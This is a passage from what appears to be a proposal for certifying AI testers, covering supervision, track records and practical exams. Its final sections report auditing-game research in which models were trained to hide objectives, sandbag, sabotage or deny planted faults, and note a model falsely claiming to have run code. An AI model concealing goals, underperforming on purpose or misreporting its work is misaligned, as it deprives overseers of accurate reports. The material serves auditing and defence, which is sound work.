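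The supervisor also needs to read raw transcripts, the full text of the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a candidate reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 4% of conversations. Her report may be clear and her statistics correct, but the transcripts may show that the scoring program counted refusals as dangerous advice. The supervisor should choose a random sample of transcripts herself. If the program had misclassified 10% of the conversations, a sample of 30 would contain at least one error about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96).

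The supervisor signs off each competence separately, recording the date and the evidence. At least two people should have seen the candidate demonstrate it, on different cases. A monthly limit like UK-SBA's would spread the decisions out.

At the end, the supervisor attests, task by task, that she would let the candidate work alone. The attestation goes to a panel of three people who have not supervised or employed the candidate. They read the log and two full case files, question the candidate about them, and decide. The panel would then have all four sources that Kleijer and colleagues list for such decisions: direct observation, monitoring over time, structured conversations and the results of the work.

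### Cases every candidate should complete

A candidate could fill a log without doing the hardest parts of the job, so the scheme should require certain kinds of case. The five below are a proposal. The examples all concern an imaginary chatbot that tutors schoolchildren, though a real candidate should work on several systems.

The first is an evaluation that the candidate carries out from design to report. The school wants to know whether the chatbot gives in when a pupil insists on a wrong answer. The candidate has to define "giving in" precisely enough that two people would count the same conversations as examples of it. She then writes the test, runs it and tells the school how far to trust the result.

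The candidate next diagnoses a problem that has several possible explanations. For example, after an update, the chatbot starts giving finished answers where it used to give hints. The cause might be a new system prompt, new weights, or a software fault that cuts off the start of long conversations. Before she tests anything, the candidate writes down what each explanation predicts. If the new prompt is the cause, for instance, restoring the old one should bring back the hints. One correct diagnosis could be luck, so she should complete at least two, with different assessors.

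She also has to make a repair and check it for side effects. She gets the chatbot to give hints again, then compares it with an unrepaired copy to see whether it now refuses to confirm correct answers. A month later she tests it again in case the fault has returned. She should do at least one repair by hand and another with an AI agent whose work she checks.

A negative finding is the easiest case to leave out. A parent complains that the chatbot is ruder to pupils with foreign names, and the candidate finds no sign of it. She has to resist both searching until something turns up and announcing that the chatbot is fair. Her report should say how big a problem she could have missed. If she saw no rude replies in a number of independent conversations, a rough upper limit for the true rate, with 95% confidence, is:

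upper limit ≈ 3 / number of conversations

With 500 conversations the limit is 0.6%.

Finally, she supervises an entry holder running prepared tests, while her own supervisor watches. The advanced credential will let her do this alone, so somebody should see her do it first.

People without a job in AI would struggle to find these cases. The certifying body could set up a clinic where candidates test chatbots for schools and charities that can't afford to hire a tester.

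### How many candidates can supervisors carry?

Supervisors have limited time, so even a scheme based on signing off competences needs an estimate of hours. As an illustration, a candidate might need 1,500 hours of practice, roughly a year of full-time work, with a supervisor present for 5% of it. BACB requires more supervision than this on its 1,500-hour route.

supervisor hours per candidate = 1,500 × 0.05 = 75

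If 100 supervisors each gave six hours a week for 46 weeks, they would provide 27,600 hours a year. That would be enough for 368 candidates at 75 hours each, or between three and four per supervisor.

The result depends on the assumptions. The BACB lets trainees have up to half of their supervision in groups of two to ten, which saves time, but reading transcripts and preparing for meetings add time.

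| Arrangement | Supervisor hours per candidate | Candidates a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% supervised, all one-to-one | 75 | 368 |
| 5% supervised, half of it in groups of three | 50 | 552 |
| 5% supervised, plus 30 hours for transcripts and preparation | 105 | 262 |
| 7.5% supervised, all one-to-one | 112.5 | 245 |
| 10% supervised, all one-to-one | 150 | 184 |

The third row is probably the most realistic. A supervisor can discuss statistics with three candidates at once, but she can't read all their transcripts in the time it takes to read one candidate's.

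Collecting enough separate judgements would also take time. Five one-hour observations for each of the eight competences would take 40 of the 75 hours. Assessing several competences in each observation would reduce this, as would leaving some of the assessment to the practical exam.

These numbers would be enough for a small scheme. But if a tenth of the roughly 12,500 people in British AI assurance wanted the credential, 100 supervisors would need more than three years to supervise them all, even at the rate in the first row. Making the credential compulsory would immediately create a queue.

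At $150 an hour, the figure Chen and colleagues used for a human safety researcher, 75 hours of supervision would cost $11,250 per candidate. That expense might be negligible for a laboratory, but not for a self-taught tester. UK-SBA's sample agreement has the candidate pay the supervisor by the hour, which gives the supervisor a reason to please the candidate or to prolong the supervision. It would be better for candidates and employers to pay into a common fund that the certifying body uses to pay supervisors. The environmental auditors in the trial described earlier reported more accurately under a similar arrangement.

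### Appointing the first supervisors

At the start, nobody will hold the advanced credential, so nobody will be qualified to supervise under the scheme's own rules. UK-SBA requires supervisors to have been certified for three years, but a new scheme can't set that requirement.

The certifying body would have to appoint a founding group of supervisors, based partly on their past work. Reputation shouldn't be enough, because a well-known researcher may never have isolated a test environment herself. Each founder should complete the same observed tasks as a candidate, with another founder watching, and take the practical exam when it is ready. Twenty founders giving 276 hours each could take on 73 candidates in the first year, at 75 hours per candidate.

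The founders' appointments should expire after, say, two years unless they have earned the credential. Otherwise the scheme would permanently exempt its most influential members from its own standard. The certifying body should also limit how many founders come from any one laboratory, or that laboratory's habits could become the definition of competence.

UK-SBA's *Probationary UKBA(cert) Manual* (2026) provides a precedent for making experienced people prove themselves again. It describes a bridging year for analysts who qualified under other schemes, during which they can practise but can't supervise anyone.

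The next decision is when newly certified people may start supervising. If a quarter of the first 368 wanted to, they would add 92 supervisors and almost double the scheme's capacity. A three-year wait would delay that increase until the fourth year. BACB lets analysts supervise in their first year of certification if an experienced consulting supervisor advises them every month. That is riskier than a three-year wait, but a new scheme probably needs the extra supervisors sooner.

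### Employers, secrets and distance

A candidate's supervisor will often be her boss. Existing rules deal mainly with the reverse problem, where the supervisor depends on the candidate. BACB bars supervisors who are employed by the trainee or subordinate to her. In UK-SBA's bridging year, nobody may choose a supervisor they manage, and heads of organisations must find someone from outside.

A manager who supervises a candidate has different temptations. She may sign too easily, because clients like certified staff, or refuse to sign for someone who plans to leave or has reported a fault that the company wanted to ignore. Banning employers from supervising would remove most of the people who can see the work, so each candidate should also have a second supervisor from outside the candidate's chain of command. If supervisors signed off each competence when the candidate showed it, one angry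 manager couldn't cancel a year's work. Candidates should also be able to appeal to the certifying body if a supervisor refuses to sign.

Confidential work is harder to handle. UK-SBA has candidates remove the names of clients, organisations and staff from their records. In an AI case, the confidential material may be the system prompt or training data that supports the diagnosis, and without it an outsider can't tell whether the candidate was right.

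The laboratory could keep the full case file and send the certifying body a short summary. It would also send a digital fingerprint of the file, a code that changes if anyone alters the contents. An outside assessor vetted by the laboratory could read a sample of the files at the laboratory. Candidates should also complete at least one case on a publicly available model, so that the panel can examine that case in full. If a laboratory refused all outside access, its staff could still apply, but more of their required cases would have to come from public models.

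Remote supervision is less of a problem in this occupation than in most because the work happens on a screen, and a supervisor in another city can see the same transcripts as one in the next room. Both behaviour-analysis bodies allow observation by video. BACB also accepts recordings, but they count towards supervised hours only if the supervisor gives feedback in real time, for example by watching the recording with the trainee and pausing to discuss it.

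An AI scheme has an extra reason to require live sessions, because a colleague or a chatbot might have done most of the work in a polished recording or case file. A supervisor can usually find out whether a candidate understands a test by asking her to change it and predict the result. Remote supervision will be hardest at the laboratories with the strictest security. They may not let anyone share a screen with an outsider, so their candidates will need a supervisor on site.

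## Judging a track record for the advanced credential

Some people will apply for the advanced credential after years of unsupervised work. A self-taught tester may already have found faults in a dozen public models, and making her start again as a trainee would waste her time and a supervisor's. The certifying body could judge her past work instead, but it would see mainly the results she chose to show, and it would have to determine how much of the work was her own.

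The table lists five kinds of result that could count. The list is a proposal, though competition platforms and security companies already score some of these results.

| Result | How an assessor verifies it | What it shows | How a candidate could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published evaluation that others have reproduced | Reruns part of it and asks the people who reproduced it what they did | She can design a test and document it | Publish only the tests that worked, or have friends reproduce an obvious result |
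| A confirmed fault report | Reads the company's reply and repeats the inputs often enough to estimate how common the fault is | She can find behaviour that the developers missed | Split one fault into several reports, or send hundreds and hide the rejections |
| A repair that held after deployment | Compares measurements from before the repair, just after it and months later | She can change a model without doing damage elsewhere | Choose a narrow measure that misses the side effects |
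| A competition result | Looks up the rank, the number of entrants and the team on the organiser's site | She does well on a defined problem with a deadline | Enter many contests and list the best results |
| A prediction of a model's behaviour, recorded in advance | Checks the date with whoever held the record, then compares the prediction with what happened | She understands models well enough to anticipate them | Make many predictions and reveal only the correct ones |

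Repairs are the most valuable part of a track record and the hardest to judge. Companies tend to call someone in when complaints are at their worst, and complaints often fall after a peak whatever anyone does. The assessor should therefore ask for a comparison with an unrepaired copy of the model. Once a company withdraws an old model, nobody can rerun a published evaluation of it, so candidates should keep the raw outputs.

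Predictions are easy to score if the candidate gives probabilities. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an 80% chance to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A candidate could get an excellent score by predicting only near-certainties, so the assessor should compare her score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that each new model will behave like the last one.

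### What security companies learned about fault reports

HackerOne runs a platform where companies receive reports of security faults, often in return for a payment called a bounty. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a hacker starts with 100 points, gains 7 for a report the company accepts, loses 5 for one that doesn't apply and loses 10 for spam. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 more, depending on how it compares with that company's usual payments.

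Totals like this reward volume. Suppose one hacker sends 100 reports, half valid and half inapplicable. Leaving bounties aside, she gains 350 points and loses 250, netting 100. Another hacker sends ten reports, all valid, and gains only 70.

HackerOne noticed the problem and added a second score, Signal, which is the average number of points per report. *Expanding Reputation* gives the range of Signal as −10 to 7. The first hacker's Signal would be 1 and the second's 7. According to *Signal and Impact*, HackerOne calculates Signal only for people with more than three closed reports, and a company that sets a minimum Signal looks at the past 365 days.

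Signal leaves out reports that hackers withdraw, which makes sense for a platform that wants to save its clients' time. But a certifying body should ask about withdrawn reports, because it wants to know how often a candidate is wrong.

Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that the security team for Node.js, a widely used programming tool, began to require a Signal of at least 1.0 after receiving more than 30 reports in a month. Anyone with a history can meet this requirement easily, since even the hacker with 50 inapplicable reports would just qualify. Newcomers could at first send a limited number of reports without a score, but since 19 February 2026 they have had to contact the team through a chat channel instead. A certifying body should accept platform scores as evidence but never require them, because a requirement would create the same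 obstacle for people who worked elsewhere.

Even the word "confirmed" needs a definition. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software project curl, reviewed 45 reported vulnerabilities, confirmed 11% of them and classed 80% as ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026). A candidate who had submitted these reports could truthfully claim that the project had accepted most of her findings as faults, though few were vulnerabilities.

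An AI system can produce a fault once and then not again in a hundred attempts with the same input, and a company may prefer not to confirm an embarrassing report. The assessor should therefore accept an independent reproduction in place of the company's confirmation, as long as the person who reproduced the fault states how often it appeared.

### Luck and undeclared attempts

Imagine 1,000 equally skilled people who each enter ten contests. Each has a 10% chance of finishing in the top tenth every time. The chance that one of them collects three or more such finishes is 1 minus the chances of getting none, one or two:

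1 − 0.9¹⁰ − (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹) − (45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸) ≈ 1 − 0.349 − 0.387 − 0.194 ≈ 0.07

About 70 of the 1,000 will therefore finish in the top tenth three or more times. That record would look like talent on a CV, although none of the 70 is better than the other 930.

Skill also affects results in real contests. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) describes a contest to predict how much energy buildings use, in which the top 10% of entrants won medals. It reports that about a third of the 29 entrants with the platform's highest title won one. They did much better than chance, but most of them still didn't win a medal.

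Suppose, then, that another 100 people enter the ten contests, each with a 30% chance of a top-tenth finish. About 62 of them will have three or more. An assessor who passed everyone with that record would pass 62 skilled people and 70 lucky ones. (The 30% is illustrative, and the example ignores the effect of the stronger entrants on everyone else's chances.)

Three good results are weaker evidence of skill when they come from more attempts. An ordinary entrant who enters three contests has a 0.1% chance of finishing in the top tenth of all three. If she enters 30, her chance of at least three such finishes is 59%. A candidate who lists three successes without saying how many contests she entered therefore gives the assessor almost no basis for judging her skill. She could also hide failures by competing under several names. If an ordinary entrant used five accounts and entered ten contests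 with each, she would have about a 30% chance of at least three top-tenth finishes on at least one account, assuming independent results.

Candidates should therefore declare every contest, fault report and repair they attempted in a fixed period, such as the past two years, and every account they used. The assessor can check part of the list against public records, and the certifying body should treat a deliberate omission as grounds for refusal. Numerai, which runs a continuing prediction tournament, avoids some of this problem by giving no title until someone has made 20 submissions and then basing the title on their average for the year.

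*Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) is a good model for declaring failures. Yao saved predictions in the project's code repository, which records the order of every change, before writing the code to test them. A copy of that record is in a public archive. The paper reports the result of every prediction, including the majority that failed, and labels five analyses as added afterwards. An assessor would learn more from a candidate's record in that form than from an unbroken run of correct predictions.

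### What Kaggle's titles are worth

Yao studied Kaggle, the largest data-science competition platform, where members submit predictions and the platform scores them against hidden answers. Members win medals for good results, and with enough medals they gain a lifetime title of Expert, Master or Grandmaster. A Grandmaster in competitions needs five gold medals, at least one of them won alone.

Kaggle also awards medals for notebooks (shared pieces of code) based on other members' votes, according to *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (2026), so a title in the notebook track partly reflects popularity. Contest medals depend on the number of teams. Under the thresholds in *DSGym* (2026), finishing in the top tenth earns gold against fewer than 100 teams but only bronze against 1,000 or more. With fewer than 250 teams, everyone in the top 40% gets a medal.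 Someone of average skill who entered ten contests of that size would have roughly an 83% chance of winning three or more medals. An assessor should record the rank and the number of teams and ignore the medal's colour.

An assessor reviewing Kaggle results should also use the final ranking. Kaggle can show competitors a public leaderboard during a contest and rank them at the end on a private one, and *MLE-bench* (2024) reports that submissions sometimes fit the public leaderboard too closely. A tester who keeps adjusting a repair until it passes a known set of questions makes the same mistake.

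Yao used 444,698 entries to 214 Kaggle competitions to test how well earlier medals predicted later results. Before ChatGPT's release, someone with one medal from the past year finished about 10 to 12 percentile points higher than someone with none. Medals older than a year added very little. This pattern continued after AI tools became common, although the titles' overall predictive power fell by about a fifth.

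Lifetime titles explained only about 5% of the variation in results within a competition, and Yao's index, which gave recent medals more weight, did only slightly better. But even a weak predictor can help with selection. When Yao picked the top 10% of entrants by title, 32% finished in the top tenth, compared with 14% of entrants picked at random.

Kaggle competitors build predictive models, so these figures may not carry over to people who diagnose faults. The decay may also have several causes, including changes in the tools and in the holders' effort. Still, tools change at least as fast in AI testing, so the advanced credential should probably depend mostly on work from the past two years.

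### Unequal access and shared credit

A laboratory employee may be able to read a model's training data and run 100,000 test conversations in an afternoon. An outsider usually sees only the public version and pays for her own use. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, the employee is almost certain to see it, while an outsider who can afford 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance. Their records will differ even if the two practitioners are equally skilled.

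The resource gap between candidates is growing as people hand experiments over to AI agents. In March 2026, three agents ran 850 experiments and helped win one of Kaggle's "playground" contests, according to NVIDIA. The assessor should ask every candidate what access and computing budget she had, and judge the choices she made with them. An outsider who worked out where a rare fault was likely to be and found it within 1,000 conversations has shown more skill than an employee whose software happened to find it.

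Team credit is a similar problem. Kaggle gives a medal to every member of a winning team, however little some of them did. Its separate points ranking divides the credit, and Yao gives the formula:

points = (100,000 / √team members) × rank^−0.75 × log₁₀(1 + log₁₀ teams) × e^(−days since the deadline / 500)

Someone who wins a 1,000-team contest alone gets about 60,200 points. Each member of a winning team of four gets half as many, so the team gets twice as many in total. After a year, more than half the points have expired. HackerOne instead gives every collaborator full points for a valid report but divides the points for the bounty according to each person's share.

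These rules limit how much teams can multiply credit, but they can't show who did the work. An AI scheme should ask each candidate which parts of a team's work were hers, and then ask her teammates separately. She should have handled at least two of her cases alone (the number is illustrative).

If AI software counts as a teammate, nobody can handle a case entirely alone. In 2025 an AI tool called Xbow reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard (The Star, *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot*, 2025). NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* credits it with finding 285 vulnerabilities. HackerOne's leaderboard now separates individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives", but this doesn't isolate human skill, because nearly all human hackers were already using AI, according to HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins.

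Asking people to declare their AI use may not help much either. Stenberg added such a question to curl's report form, but according to LWN's account of his talk, it worked for only three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. When he banned offenders, they could open new accounts. The project stopped paying bounties in January 2026 because it received so many poor reports. By April most reports still came from people using AI, but the reports were of high quality, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Using AI is therefore a poor reason to reject a record. The certifying body needs to know whether the candidate understands the work, and it can find out by questioning her.

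### Ontario's route for experienced practitioners

Ontario had to deal with experienced but uncertified people when it began to regulate behaviour analysts by law on 1 July 2024. Those who already held BACB's main credential could use it to register. The province opened a second transitional route for those who didn't.

The College of Psychologists of Ontario (now CPBAO) said applicants had to have practised at some point in the three years before the law took effect. They also needed 1,500 hours of competent practice in the four years before they applied. Under CPBAO's *Evidence of Current Practice of the Profession of Applied Behaviour Analysis*, assessing clients, designing treatments and supervising staff counted, but conferences, coursework and advice given without responsibility for a client did not.

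Besides the required hours, applicants needed a statement of competence from a qualified behaviour analyst or from a psychologist with expertise in the field. They also had to pass the professional exam and complete a course and assessment in law and ethics, as CPBAO's *Behaviour Analyst Transitional Route 2* sets out. A panel could require more training. The route closed on 30 June 2026. Newcomers must now complete 1,500 hours of supervised practice and the same two assessments.

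Ontario thus accepted past practice in place of supervised practice, hour for hour, but still required the exam. An AI scheme should do the same, but be more cautious about the hours, since they show that someone has been working recently but little about how well. Ontario's exclusions would be easy to adapt, so time spent reading papers, taking courses or giving casual advice on someone else's model shouldn't count.

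### A route for the self-taught

The route below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. People who take it earn the same advanced credential as everyone else, so they don't have to explain a lesser version to employers.

The candidate first submits a full list of her attempts over the past two years, then a portfolio of six cases. She chooses three of the cases, and the assessor chooses the other three from the list, including at least one failure. Together, the six should cover the kinds of case that supervised candidates complete, from designing an evaluation to reporting a negative finding. A self-taught tester has probably never supervised anyone, so she would have to do that under observation before she qualified.

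Two assessors then interview the candidate with her raw data on the screen. Suppose she claims that a repair cut a chatbot's flattery from 30% of conversations to 12%, or 48 out of 400. The assessors notice that she left out another 40 conversations because the software had cut them short. If the chatbot had flattered the user in all 40, the rate after the repair would be 88 out of 440, or 20%. A good candidate can explain why she excluded those conversations and whether the repair would still look worthwhile at 20%. The assessors can also change the scoring rule and ask her to predict the effect.

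Three referees confirm the facts. At least one should have received a report from the candidate and acted on it, and another should have tried to reproduce her work or argued against it. The certifying body should ask them specific questions, such as who first suspected the fault and whether the candidate ever withdrew a finding. General praise is less useful, because supervisors' ratings of American hospital doctors were poor predictors of the doctors' results.

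Finally, the candidate takes the same practical exam as everyone else, on models with known faults and with the same conditions and access. The exam corrects for several weaknesses in the portfolio, because candidates can't choose which cases to reveal or spend more on computing than others. Success would still depend partly on luck, so the panel should consider the exam and the portfolio together.

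A candidate who falls short in one competence could complete supervised practice in that competence alone. If assessing a portfolio took 15 hours, that would be a fifth of the 75 hours estimated for supervising a trainee. The certifying body could then keep the fee low, which matters most to people without an employer to pay it.

### Verifying work that has to stay secret

Much of the best work will be inside laboratories. The sealed case files proposed for trainees can't help with work that predates the scheme, because nobody took a digital fingerprint of it at the time. Assessors would have to rely instead on the laboratory's own dated records, such as its code history and messages about the fault.

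An assessor whom the laboratory has vetted could visit and see a numbered list of the candidate's cases, with the details removed. She would pick several at random, so that the laboratory couldn't offer only the successes. For each, she would read the file and answer a fixed set of questions about whether the candidate proposed the explanation that turned out to be correct, whether the candidate recorded the failed runs, and whether the fault had returned three months after the repair. She would give the certifying body only her answers, so the prompts, data and code would not leave the laboratory.

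Predictions are easier to keep secret. The candidate writes down what she expects an unreleased model to do, adds random characters so that nobody can guess the text, and sends the certifying body only a fingerprint of the result. Once the outcome is known, the vetted assessor checks that the text matches the fingerprint. The candidate has to number her predictions and account for all of them, because otherwise she could file a hundred and reveal only the best ten.

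This method depends on the laboratory providing complete records, but a laboratory benefits from having certified staff. It could also refuse to cooperate with someone who left after a dispute. Such a candidate should be able to demonstrate the same technique on a public model, even if the new case is less impressive than the one she can't discuss.

### Should the founders be exempt from the exam?

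When the scheme begins, some well-known practitioners will expect to receive the credential without an exam, and they have a reasonable case. The people who write the first exam can't sit it fairly, because they know the answers. The exam will also be untested, so if a respected diagnostician fails it, the fault may lie with the exam. And if the best people in the field refuse to join the scheme, it will be hard to persuade anyone else.

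Fame is an unreliable guide to current skill, for the same reasons as any other track record. A founder may be known for one lucky discovery, for a team's work, or for methods that suited the models of five years ago. A permanent exemption from the exam would also be hard to defend to a self-taught candidate who has to pass it to earn the same title.

The practical objections can be answered. The founders could split into two groups, each writing a set of cases for the other to solve. During a trial period, nobody would lose the credential because of a poor result, and the certifying body would use the results to find bad questions. It needs experienced people for that trial.

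If the scheme admits founders on their records, their admission should expire. The two-year limit suggested for founding supervisors could apply to everyone admitted this way, though Yao's finding that a medal loses most of its predictive value after a year suggests that even two years is generous. The public register should mark these people as provisional until they pass. If the scheme only closed the route to new applicants, as Ontario did, the people already admitted would keep an untested credential indefinitely.

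If the founders' exemptions all expired at once, many founders could fail or lose interest at the same time and leave the scheme short of supervisors, so the expiry dates should be staggered over several months. The rules should also require outside board members to consent to any extension, because otherwise the founders could vote to renew their own exemption.

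## Practical examinations on models with known faults

Both routes to the advanced credential end with the same practical exam. Models from real work would make poor exam cases because nobody knows all their faults. If a candidate reports no faults, an assessor can't tell whether the model has none or the candidate missed them. A candidate who does report a fault may have overlooked others.

Examiners train a model to misbehave in a particular way, so they know the correct answer when they ask candidates to find out what is wrong with it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments, and use them to test auditing methods and teams. Nobody appears to have used them to certify individuals, so the exam described here is a proposal, though most of its parts come from published experiments.

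### From choosing a fault to scoring the report

The examiners first choose a behaviour that would matter in practice. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in models that answer medical questions. One model favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, another favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. A medical model could plausibly pick up any of these biases from ordinary training data.

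The next step is to train the fault into the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted faults, using two methods. They trained some on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had behaved that way. The models often admitted the fault when asked, which would make an exam too easy, so the researchers trained them again not to admit it.

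The examiners must then confirm that the model has the intended fault. Wang and colleagues compare how often a model gives the biased answer when the patient belongs to the relevant group with how often it does so when that detail is missing. A model that recommends aggressive treatment to everyone has a different fault from the one in the answer key. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made a similar check before using AuditBench's smaller models. They compared each model with the original to see how clearly it showed its fault, then chose seven to test using criteria fixed in advance. An examiner who skipped this step might fail a candidate for finding nothing in a model that training had not given the fault.

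The examiners should also measure how often the fault appears. If it appears at random in one conversation in 1,000 and the candidate has time for 300, she has a 26% chance of seeing it.

Some of the models must be clean, or a candidate could safely report a fault in every one. The clean models also need some harmless extra training, because otherwise candidates could pick out the faulty ones by signs of tampering. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave two of their three clean models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

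All candidates should have the same tools, computing budget and time. Examiners also have to decide whether to provide an earlier version of each model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a way to isolate a planted behaviour by comparing the model's weights before and after the training that introduced it. Practitioners often have an earlier version, so some cases should include one, but if every case did, the exam might test little besides this comparison. A few faults should also lie outside the weights, for example in the system prompt or in software that cuts off the start of long conversations, so that candidates don't learn to blame the training every time.

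For each model, the candidate states the probability that it has a fault, describes the fault and submits the evidence. Assessors score the finding, the evidence and the false alarms separately, since a single total would let a lucky guess make up for missing evidence. Taylor and colleagues used similar rules. To win, their testers had to give at least a 90% probability of a fault for every faulty model and no more than 50% for any clean one. The referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least four out of seven for legibility.

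### What auditing games have shown so far

Researchers call an exercise like this an auditing game. The best known comes from Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model in that game had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Anthropic describes how four human teams investigated the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found the hidden objective. The result is encouraging, but with only four teams the true success rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 99%. The game also used a single faulty model, so it could not measure false alarms.

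Taylor and colleagues' game went much worse for the testers. A team of three or four people examined five models, two of which were sandbagging (performing worse on tests than they could). After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly. It was suspicious of all three clean models, and the one model it thought fit for deployment was a sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

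The team's overall probabilities were badly calibrated. Their Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes (lower is better), was about 0.63 in the first round and 0.45 in the second, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, and the 90% rule gave it a reason to. An exam that used the Brier score instead would reward candidates for reporting what they believed.

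In a third auditing game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two clean ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman then had two hours to classify the five models, and got them all right. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did, and Bowman has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits.

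The three games differed in their faults, tools and time limits, so they can't show which testers were best. They were also designed to test methods or teams, not to certify the people who took part. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

Most of the numerical evidence comes from AI agents, because an agent can attempt the same case many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. Its success depended on tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

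Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent ten guesses per model. The agent identified the fault in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Some faults were much easier to identify than others. The chat-only agent recognised an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17.

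The agent's success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 faults were the same. Two exams with the same faults could therefore differ greatly in difficulty. Examiners would have to try each case on people before using it to set a cut score, but Anthropic says it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results.

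### How many cases an exam needs

If a competent candidate finds a planted fault 80% of the time and a weak one finds it 40% of the time, then 80% of competent candidates will pass an examination with a single case, but so will 40% of weak ones. The detection rates here are illustrative, because no study has measured them for individuals.

A better exam would have eight faulty models and require candidates to find at least six of the faults. If p is the chance of finding each one, the chance of passing is:

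28p⁶(1 − p)² + 8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸

The three terms are the chances of finding exactly six, seven and eight faults. They add up to about 80% for a competent candidate (0.29 + 0.34 + 0.17) and about 5% for a weak one (0.041 + 0.008 + 0.001).

If 600 of 1,000 candidates are competent, about 480 competent candidates and 20 weak ones pass the longer exam, so 96% of the new credential holders are competent. In a single-case exam, 160 weak candidates would have passed. But 120 competent people still fail the longer exam, almost a quarter of everyone who fails.

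| Rule | Competent candidates who pass | Weak candidates who pass | Competent people failed, out of 600 | Weak people passed, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 80% | 40% | 120 | 160 |
| Five of eight | 94% | 17% | 34 | 69 |
| Six of eight | 80% | 5% | 120 | 20 |
| Eight of twelve | 93% | 6% | 44 | 23 |

Lowering the requirement to five faults would allow most of the competent candidates who would otherwise fail to pass, but it would more than triple the number of weak candidates who pass. Adding four more cases would help nearly as many competent candidates without that increase. A resit on new cases would also help. If everyone who failed the six-of-eight exam retook it once, with no change in skill, only about 25 competent candidates would fail both times, while the number of weak candidates who passed would rise to about 39.

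All these figures assume that finding one fault makes a candidate neither more nor less likely to find another. This is probably false if several cases depend on the same technique. Suppose the eight cases were four pairs, and anyone who found one fault in a pair also found the other. The pass rate for competent candidates would barely change, at 82%, but for weak ones it would rise from 5% to 18%. The examiners should therefore vary the behaviours, the training methods and the techniques needed to find the faults. After each exam, they should check whether candidates tend to solve particular cases together.

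Adding clean models to the exam would exclude more of the weak candidates. Suppose the exam includes four clean models and allows one false alarm. If a competent candidate wrongly reports a fault in each clean model 10% of the time and a weak one 40% (also illustrative), 95% of competent candidates would meet this condition, compared with 48% of weak ones. If the exam also applied the six-of-eight rule, about 450 competent and ten weak candidates would earn the credential, assuming that false alarms are unrelated to the number of faults found.

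Twelve models at three hours each would take 36 hours, so candidates would need several sittings. The team in Taylor and colleagues' study spent 240 person-hours on five models and still misjudged three, so examiners would have to choose faults that a good candidate can find in the time allowed.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A candidate who can find planted faults may be worse at finding natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults developed more diffusely, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same harmless quirks by different methods and found that the method strongly affects how easily tools for reading a model's internals can detect the quirks.

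Training can also damage a model. Wang and colleagues found that one earlier set of planted-fault models scored only 86% as well as the original model on a test of conversation, and 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. In another set, a damaged model kept repeating itself. A candidate could tell that such a model had been tampered with without finding its fault.

But the exam isn't always easier when a model is damaged or has been trained directly to show a fault. Wang and colleagues report that one tool for reading a model's internals worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model directly to sandbag may produce a fault that is harder to detect than an accidental one.

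The examiners can reduce the damage by blending the faulty model with the original, as Wang and colleagues propose:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × faulty weights

When q is 1, the model has the full fault and all the damage. The examiners can lower q until the model converses normally, then check that the fault is still there.

Better still, some cases should use natural faults that other people have already confirmed. Kane and colleagues studied two such faults. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Finding prompts that trigger the Qwen fault took a large automated search. Laboratories could also contribute withdrawn versions of their own models, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o. If candidates who did well on planted faults did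 no better than others on natural ones, the certifying body would know that its exam was measuring the wrong skill.

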